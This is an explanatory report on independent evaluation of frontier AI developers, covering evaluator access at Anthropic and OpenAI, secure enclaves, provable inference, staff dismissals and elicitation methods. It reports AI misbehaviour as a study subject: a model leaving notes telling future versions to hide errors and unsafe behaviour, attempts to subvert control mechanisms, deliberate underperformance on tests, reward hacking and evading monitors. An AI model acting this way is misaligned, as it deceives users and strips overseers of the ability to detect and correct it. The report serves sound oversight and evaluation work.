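The two sides have seven questions to settle before the work begins. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from AI that developers use internally, so they answer the first question only for those risks.

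| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems and practices do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at least, and other areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure; staff; documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously, with repeated flexible reviews as a stopgap |
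| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses; at intervals; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
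| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; in time, government for the gravest unresolved cases |

Under a principle of parity, evaluators gathering information see what the company's own staff see when they do the same kind of work. Charnock and colleagues base this on the access given to employees who assess risk, or to senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator needs more, the developer must provide it or explain its specific reason for refusing.

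Parity with employees gives evaluators less access than it may suggest, because an employee who assesses biological risk has no reason to read customers' conversations or the payroll. It is also fairly easy to check, since someone can compare the evaluator's permissions with those of a named employee. Its weakness is that evaluators see only what the company shows its own safety staff, so if managers keep a training run secret from the risk team, the evaluators won't know about it either.

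### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to publish their evidence and conclusions.

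Some partners get less access than this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publishing rights and employee-like access.

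SecureBio is in the lowest tier. After a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. A review of a single chapter may not need more access, but requiring Anthropic's approval to publish weakens it, since readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable review to appear.

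Only METR is in the highest tier. Following the parity principle, six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement matters because employees usually share little when they are unsure what they are allowed to discuss.

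Accounts differ on what METR may see. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. UA.News lists the same three as categories that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture, the basic design of the model. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing text, monitoring its chain of thought would catch less. METR could allow for this in its conclusions if it could see the design, even if it couldn't describe it. Otherwise, it would have to rely on what Anthropic told it.

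### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI set out its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company gives each of its four assessors the access it judges necessary for the task, which can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and talks with staff.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the task covers models' attempts to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms and those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team will see relevant code and datasets, and results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards. The team can also send questions to checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI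 may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's alignment assessment can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, records of the model's behavior in training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Within those limits, METR chooses its own priorities and experiments. OpenAI has so far agreed to the monitoring assessment only in principle. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the alignment work is narrower than METR proposed in October.

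Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most exact terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They will have access to a handful of models with raw chains of thought, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts. Transluce can run some of its own tools on the models and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

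Goodfire, whose role is closer to a consultant's, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour.

Anthropic gives one team, METR, a wide view, so it can follow a problem from a training run to the alerts it caused and the people who answered them. OpenAI gives narrower tasks to four teams with different methods, which makes it clearer what each team did and did not examine. But a problem can cross the boundaries between tasks. If Transluce finds that a test misses a kind of deception, the cause may lie in training data that its agreement doesn't cover. METR works at both companies, so it can compare the two approaches from experience.

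### The dispute over employee-level access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, is one of the researchers who say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. She told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work.

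An approved list changes what evaluators are likely to hear. The company will naturally choose people who know the system well, and may leave out the engineer who thinks it doesn't work. That engineer can still approach Apollo, but only if they are willing for OpenAI to know. Internal messages would partly make up for this, because they show what staff knew and when, and weren't written for an evaluator. They also contain a lot of private or irrelevant material, so a developer has a fair reason not to open all of them. The developer could instead open only the channels of the teams under review. Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels among the ways evaluators could gather information.

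Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that in a truly independent investigation the company would not decide much of what assessors examine or offer each assessor different terms. The objection to company control is sound, but different terms are easier to defend, because an assessor reviewing alignment tests needs different material from one studying a training run.

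OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can request an official statement about something they learned informally.

The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce, which negotiated the terms, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI instead argues that the access is enough for the claims under review. That could be correct, but it has to be checked for each claim.

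### The least access that could refute a claim

For each of Apollo's four claims, for example, an evaluator can ask what finding would disprove it and what access they would need to obtain that finding.

| Claim | A finding that would refute it | Least access needed | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training episodes in which the model undermined a control and earned a higher reward for it | Training records with actions and rewards | Code, datasets and training results with rewards, for agreed runs |
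| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | One repeatable test in which the model tries to subvert a control | The public interface for a released model; a checkpoint for an unreleased one | Questions to selected models and checkpoints |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One real attempt in the company's own work | Logs of internal use, including sessions that the monitor did not flag | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, in the first stage |
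| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that subverts a control while its reasoning raises no alarm | Raw reasoning, the monitor's verdicts and a way to make the model misbehave | Available reasoning, monitoring systems, and tools and computing power for independent tests |

Checking the four claims doesn't require the weights, but three of them require records or reasoning that customers never see, which supports Casper and colleagues' point about outside-the-box access. The claim about training is the clearest example. Before the pilot, OpenAI had reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Questioning the finished model might never have revealed this.

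Flagged behaviour alone would be a poor basis for judging the claim about internal use, because it includes only what the monitor caught. To find what the monitor missed, Apollo would need to draw its own random sample from all the sessions. Testing the claim about detectable reasoning may also require more than the minimum access. If ordinary prompts don't make the model misbehave, evaluators might have to fine-tune it until it does, then check whether the monitor detects the misbehaviour. OpenAI's published list for the first stage doesn't mention fine-tuning.

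An evaluator may have enough access to refute a claim but far too little to support it. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one of every 10,000 internal sessions (an invented figure). An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions has only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt. The evaluator would have to read about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance, and would still need to recognise the attempt.

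Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general objection that even after companies promise to let evaluators in, someone still has to make sure the results are useful. The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. More material would have made that problem worse.

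METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the same difficulty, even though METR had unusually good access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which left readers in a weaker position to judge.

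The objection doesn't justify narrow access, since nobody can test a claim about training rewards without the training records. It does mean an agreement should specify more than which rooms and files are open. The evaluator needs a claim that could turn out to be false, enough time and staff to search for the evidence, and the right to choose the sample. Readers need to know what the company refused to show. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how each decision affected its conclusions.

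## Protecting secrets during an evaluation

Developers often limit access to protect their models' weights and architecture, their training methods and their customers' data. Evaluators also have secrets, above all their test questions, which lose their value once a developer could have trained a model on them. In an ordinary test, one side has to trust the other, because either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers or the developer sends its model to the evaluator.

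### What each side could lose

| Secret | Whose it is | Who could leak it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | A thief with an evaluator's stolen login; an insider who copies the files | The thief can run the model without safeguards |
| Architecture and training methods | Developer | An evaluator who joins a rival, talks too freely or describes too much in a report | The rival catches up faster |
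| Customer data | Developer and its customers | An evaluator who copies conversations into notes or loses a laptop | Private or commercial information gets out, and customers may sue |
| Test questions and marking methods | Evaluator | A developer that stores the questions and later trains on them, by accident or on purpose | Scores stop reflecting what the model can do |
| Unrepaired faults | Both | Anyone who has seen the draft findings | Attackers can use the fault before the developer fixes it |

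During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a fault in one of the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made the system misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor that traffic. Anyone who knew about the fault could have exploited it until Anthropic fixed it.

Test questions leak easily because they reach the developer's servers as plain text. The developer can promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't confirm that the promise is kept, and an engineer may later add stored prompts to the training data without knowing they are test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined.

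Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a 200-question test, and 60 of the questions then leak into its training data. If it now gets all 60 right and still answers half of the other 140, its score rises from 50% to 65% without any gain in ability. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is, but in a test of safeguards, a leak could make it look safer, because it may have learned to refuse those particular questions. Developers benefit when their models look safer than they are, so evaluators have the most reason to keep safeguard tests secret.

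### Rooms, logs and rules for people

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, ran three workshops on these risks with evaluators, developers and security specialists. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sorts the risks into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that continues after it should have ended. It rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending the model questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure. It then proposes technical, procedural and contractual measures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

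The framework lets a developer respond to a particular risk instead of refusing access. For example, a locked room adds little security if the evaluator only sends questions to a public product. But the severity ratings are expert judgements, and the categories mostly describe threats to the developer's model rather than to the evaluator's questions. Google funded the project and has such models to protect.

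Charnock and colleagues draw their measures from fields where inspectors already see trade secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable office with workstations, and the inspectors can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts examine the other side's source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office. They can't take a copy away, and a log records each inspection.

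A developer can give evaluators company laptops and a separate room in the same way. But evaluators then can't use their own software until the developer installs it, and a separate room prevents some of the chance conversations that make working on site useful. Read-only access is often not enough for model evaluators because they have to run experiments, while a patent expert mainly needs to read code.

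*Least-privilege access* means giving people only the permissions their task requires. International nuclear inspectors work under a similar restriction. They visit agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the state's representatives may accompany them. Such limits work best when inspectors know in advance where to look. An AI evaluator who finds something unexpected may need new permissions, and each request takes time and reveals to the developer what the evaluator suspects.

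Logging has the same drawback. A log can expose an evaluator who copies files without permission and help the developer cut off access quickly. But it also shows the developer which records evaluators are reading and which employees they have contacted. The developer could reduce this problem by letting only its security staff read the logs, and only to investigate suspected misuse.

Before the evaluator's notes leave the building, the developer's lawyers can check them, or a third party can hold them. Research centres that store health records also screen material before researchers take it out. The drawback is that the reviewer learns the findings early and might remove embarrassing facts along with the trade secrets. Agreeing in advance on a list of permitted deletions would make it harder to remove those facts. The two sides negotiate separately over what the evaluator may publish.

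Developers can also vet the evaluators themselves, much as states must approve individual nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. They can also require a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues compare this to a one-year American ban on certain senior bank examiners doing paid work for a bank they have supervised. But that ban mainly discourages examiners from favouring a future employer, whereas a ban on joining a competitor protects secrets. AI evaluators may need both rules, which together would close off many of the jobs in their field for a year. Evaluation organisations would then find it harder to recruit, or have to pay people during the waiting period.

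An organisation that works for several developers can also separate its teams, so that people studying one company's models can't open files about another's. METR is an obvious candidate for this arrangement. Complete separation would prevent comparisons between companies, so the teams should still be able to share methods and general lessons.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The other auditors would have to rely on those members' judgement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. At least one auditor should then compare a sample of the summaries with the originals, because a summary can leave out a crucial fact.

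### Running a secret test on a secret model

All these measures require trust in people. A *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory, reduces the need for that trust because even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. It can also prove to outsiders which software it is running, which is called *attestation*.

Chip makers must build a unique secret number into each chip and publish a certificate that lets anyone check that the chip is genuine. The chip uses its secret to sign a report on its software. It also creates a temporary key to encrypt its memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Large models need graphics processors as well as ordinary ones, so both kinds must support enclaves. Intel and AMD make suitable ordinary processors, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor with this protection.

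Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave through PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and marking code. If the two sets of code have to fit together, each side can give the other a fake model or test in the same format to practise on.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
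3. The enclave produces a signed report containing a *hash* of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. Both sides upload their files over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reads the other's code, except for any hidden passages, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

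The hidden passages in step 5 could contain code that sends the questions to the developer. To prevent this, a program checks that the passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This works because even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers.

In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small rehearsal that used public stand-ins for the secrets, with GPT-2, an old open model, replacing Anthropic's model and five rows from a public biology dataset replacing the institute's questions. Preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the result.

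The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but not that either would trust the enclave with a real secret. The model's architecture was visible throughout, and the test was far too small to show how a large model would run across many processors. In a large cluster, the timing of messages between processors might reveal something about the model. Researchers had also broken earlier kinds of enclave, for instance by measuring side effects of the computation.

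The first tests with real secrets followed in 2026. The auditing institute AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. The Singapore AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers.

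The organisations that ran the tests reported these results themselves, and Trask and colleagues admit important gaps. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using open components, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to check that it matched the published version. An enclave is meant to protect users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this test, Google owned the model under evaluation, ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's signed report, so AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google.

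Enclaves slow the work by less than 5%, so computing is a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review. Secrecy also makes faults harder to fix, because a developer that never sees the questions can't study the answers that went wrong. The evaluator could describe a fault in general terms or reveal a few questions as examples.

Interest in the technique extends beyond these tests. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. Anthropic has described how it could use similar methods in its ordinary service to protect its weights from theft and keep users' data private.

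### Proving which model answered

The enclave's signed report identifies the software, but doesn't by itself show that the hidden weights are the ones customers use. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists other substitutions that would save a company money, such as using a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or giving the model less time to reason. If the company does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text they receive.

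*Provable inference* lets outsiders check that a public service runs the same model an evaluator tested. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code that binds the developer to them without revealing them. With each answer, the server supplies evidence that those weights produced it from the given prompt. The check requires the evaluator's test and the public service to use the same commitment.

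*Sable* (2026) distinguishes four sources of evidence: trusted hardware, repeating the computation, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proof. Trusted hardware requires trusting the chip maker. Repeating the computation means giving someone else the weights, which the developer wanted to avoid. A statistical fingerprint can match the wrong model. A cryptographic proof depends only on mathematical assumptions, and anyone can check it later without the weights.

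Such proofs take a lot of computing time. *Sable* reports that earlier systems took up to fifteen minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small for a frontier model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving a run of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, took 94.8 seconds for a context of 8 tokens (words or parts of words) and 99.0 seconds for 16. The time hardly changed because most of it depends on the model's weights rather than the length of the text. At 95 seconds each, 1,000 proofs made one after another would take more than 26 hours.

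Checking only part of the computation takes less time. The server first commits to a record of the whole computation and only then learns which parts it must prove, so it can't do only those parts honestly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a method of this kind cut the time from minutes to milliseconds. But the guarantee is weaker, because it relies on statistical differences between models and the sample might miss cheating.

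A valid proof can still be misleading if it covers an altered version of the model. Many proof systems require whole numbers, while commercial models use fractions, so someone has to convert the model first. In early experiments for *Seal, Then Sample*, a poor conversion made TinyLlama produce nonsense. A proof could have shown that this damaged model ran correctly, but it would not have provided useful evidence about the original. *FlashProve-Next* aims to prove the computation that the company actually runs, without revealing even how many layers the model has. For now, an evaluator could reasonably ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, but not for a full proof of every answer from a frontier model.

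### The dismissals at OpenAI

Technical protection can't control what employees tell an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

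The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a suspected leak about the design of OpenAI's models. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that the Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

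OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Signal was not an approved channel, but the company says this was not the only reason it dismissed them. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing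 an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, and a company can have good reason to punish a leak even if the employee meant well. But the design OpenAI wanted to protect was also a safety concern, and evaluators wouldn't hear about that concern if all discussion of architecture counted as a leak. Anthropic faces the same conflict. The Wall Street Journal lists model architectures among the things Anthropic's staff may not share with METR, which supports Reuters' account that these are off limits.

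ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, warning that their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. Both claims come from people in dispute with the company, but the effect is plausible, since employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Evaluators therefore have less reason to conclude that employees have no concerns when none are raised with them.

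Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact between staff and auditors. The rules could list the permitted topics, people and channels, and require a written reason for any punishment. Technical exchanges could go through a channel that keeps records, which would help an employee answer a false accusation. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the records that employee would need. Employees with concerns about the company would need a separate channel that their managers can't read.

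### When a court demands the records

Evaluators can't promise complete secrecy, even under a non-disclosure agreement, because a court can order them to hand over their records. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an evaluator's notes may show what the company knew. In a copyright case, notes on training data could be relevant.

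Hiring an outside expert doesn't guarantee secrecy, as the Capital One case shows. The bank argued that its consultant's report was protected because the consultant wrote it for expected lawsuits. The court disagreed because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. A court could treat a report on a routine safety evaluation the same way.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators and developers agree before work begins on how to handle legal demands for documents. An evaluator who receives one would tell the developer, unless the law forbids it, so that the developer has time to object. The evaluator would also ask the court for a protective order, which limits who can see the documents and how they may use them. Even without a lawsuit, evaluators may have to report some findings to the authorities, depending on the law and their role.

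Evaluators can reduce the risk by leaving raw logs and customer data on the developer's machines. But they then depend on the developer to preserve the evidence for their conclusions, and a court can still order the developer to hand it over. Deleting notes is risky too, since courts can penalise people who expect a lawsuit and destroy relevant records. The contract should state how long each side keeps its records and who pays the evaluator's lawyers if a demand arrives.

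## Finding out what a model can do

Even an honest score is only a minimum for what a model can do, because better elicitation may bring out more ability. This elicitation gap can be large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Criminals and hostile states can keep working on a model long after an evaluator's access has ended, so a test that misses much of the model's ability can make it seem safer than it is.

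### Why tests understate ability

| Cause | What happens in the test | Who can cure it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines a task it could do | The developer, by supplying a helpful-only model and switching off classifiers |
| Poor tools | The model knows what to do but can't run the program or keep track of a long task | The developer, by sharing its best software; the evaluator, by adapting it to the task |
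| Small computing budget | The test stops while the model is still making progress | Whoever pays for the computing, usually the developer or a government |
| Few attempts | A model that succeeds only sometimes happens to fail every time | The evaluator, given enough money and time |
| Short testing time | Testers don't learn how to get the best from a new model | The developer, by giving access earlier |
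| Recognition of the test | The model behaves differently from how it would in real use | The evaluator, with realistic tasks; the developer, with records of real use to copy |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model hides an ability | The developer, by providing raw reasoning and fine-tuning; the evaluator, by using them |

Evaluators call the software that connects a model to its tools *scaffolding*. The British and American institutes had trouble with it in December 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the early copy they received had problems calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better adapted to tools might still score higher.

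Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use, which keeps costs down and makes results comparable. These limits mattered less with older models, which soon got stuck, so a larger allowance mostly wasted money. But UK AISI and the security company Irregular found evidence that the limits now make hacking tests understate what models can do. In a later study of seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models gained the most. A fixed limit therefore understates a new model's ability more than an old one's, which makes progress look slower than it is.

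Time is harder to get. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that UK AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before its release. In four days, testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they can read the results, improve their tools and try again only a few times.

### From the threat to the score

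Suppose the partners want to know whether a model would let a criminal with little skill break into a small company's network. This threat question sets the attacker's skill and budget, the target and what counts as success. UK AISI points out that attackers differ in how well they can write prompts, judge the answers and pay for computing. Testers concerned with a hostile state should use elaborate tools and large budgets, while those concerned with an amateur shouldn't count a success that needed an expert's hints. A test can easily end up measuring something other than the threat it was meant for. METR acknowledged that its early tasks measured something like general engineering and research ability at a professional level, and weren't closely tied to the steps of a particular attack.

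The developer then supplies the helpful-only model, and the testers build its tools. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) require that the model at least be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and manage a task too long for it to read at once. Testers should use the best-performing version of the scaffolding available. METR expected developers to have much better scaffolding than its own, which is a good reason for developers to share theirs. OpenAI gave outside assessors of GPT-5.6 Sol a guide to setting up Codex, its programming agent (METR, 2026).

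Next, the testers divide their tasks into two sets. They improve the prompts and tools on the *development set*, then measure the model on a *test set* kept out of tuning. If they used the same tasks for both, they might write hints that fit only those tasks and mistake their own knowledge for the model's. UK AISI's protocol also requires a baseline, a pilot study and care that test material doesn't leak into the tuning. Suppose a model solves 20% of the test tasks before tuning and 45% afterwards, so elicitation has added 25 percentage points. If the tuned model solves 80% of the development tasks, though, much of the tuning may fit only those tasks, and a less specialised version might do better on the test set.

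Some failures will remain, and METR's guidelines sort them by how easily someone could fix them:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy remedy that works for almost any task. The model refuses, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions. Testers fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point. Testers try to cure them on the development set, but any that appear in the final test count against the model.
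- *Trade-offs* have a remedy that may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step avoids mistakes on a short task but may run out of budget on a long one. Testers can correct these as they appear, or do their best on the development set and count the rest as real.

The guidelines are stricter about discounting successes, because testers who hope for a reassuring result could dismiss an unwelcome one as an accident. Testers may alter and rerun a task after a seemingly accidental success only if the task or agent has a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it much easier than the first human testers did. Testers must also explain each failure in writing so that an outside reviewer can check how they classified it. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

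Evaluators can check the whole procedure by trying it on a *password-locked* model, which its makers have trained to act less able than it is unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation works, the model should score the same with or without the password. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation techniques on such models. A technique that fails on them deserves little trust, but one that succeeds might still fail on a model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it.

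A score also needs a human comparison. UK AISI gave its science questions to people with doctorates or similar professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model could therefore beat the experts in biology with a score of only 45%. The comparison should account for cost too. In the o1 test, the institutes spent much less on the models than it would have cost to pay people for the same tasks, so the results may understate what an attacker could get from the models by spending as much as people would cost.

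Testers then read the *transcripts*, the records of everything the model wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate can't show whether a bug made a task unsolvable, or how much the score would rise with more engineering. Agents now produce too much text for people to read all of it, so NIST and UK AISI have worked with other evaluators on a method for building automated readers and checking their accuracy.

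The last step is to report the likely gap. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests that another team then try to improve it. If the first team's agent solves 14 of 40 tasks and the second team's solves 17 (invented figures), the first result was at least 7.5 percentage points too low. The second team needs access to the same model, so the developer has to agree to this check in advance.

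### How many attempts are enough

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that it fails *k* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 5% success rate has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Those extra attempts help an attacker who is looking for a flaw in a copy of some software and can try 50 times in private, but not one whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

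The same formula shows how little a run of failures proves. Suppose a model fails all of 30 independent attempts. The highest success rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is about 9.5%, which is the solution of (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 30 attempts. To bring the bound below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row.

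In the o1 test, the American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. o1 succeeded in 35% of all attempts and solved 18 challenges (45%) at least once. If every challenge had been equally hard, it would have solved almost 99% of them. It must have averaged roughly three-quarters successful attempts on the 18 it solved, and it failed all ten attempts on each of the other 22. Testers therefore need to apply the formula to each task separately, not to an average success rate. Ten failures on one challenge are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so o1 might have solved some of the 22 with more attempts.

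### Tests that several institutes or developers ran together

The two institutes had published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month before the o1 test, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. They then used the upgraded Sonnet as one of the comparison models for o1. Each institute ran its own tests of o1, and they worked together on methods and interpretation.

o1 did better than the older models in the American institute's hacking tests but not in the British institute's. It solved 45% of the 40 American challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best older model. With so few challenges, each figure has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the lead could be partly luck. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had kept private. At the easier level it called "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and the best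 older model 90%. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, both solved 46%. Either institute would have been overconfident if it had relied only on its own results.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the American transcripts. They judged how realistic the challenges were and what the models' strengths would mean for real attacks, which a pass rate doesn't measure. UK AISI and CAISI still test models together, and in July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking.

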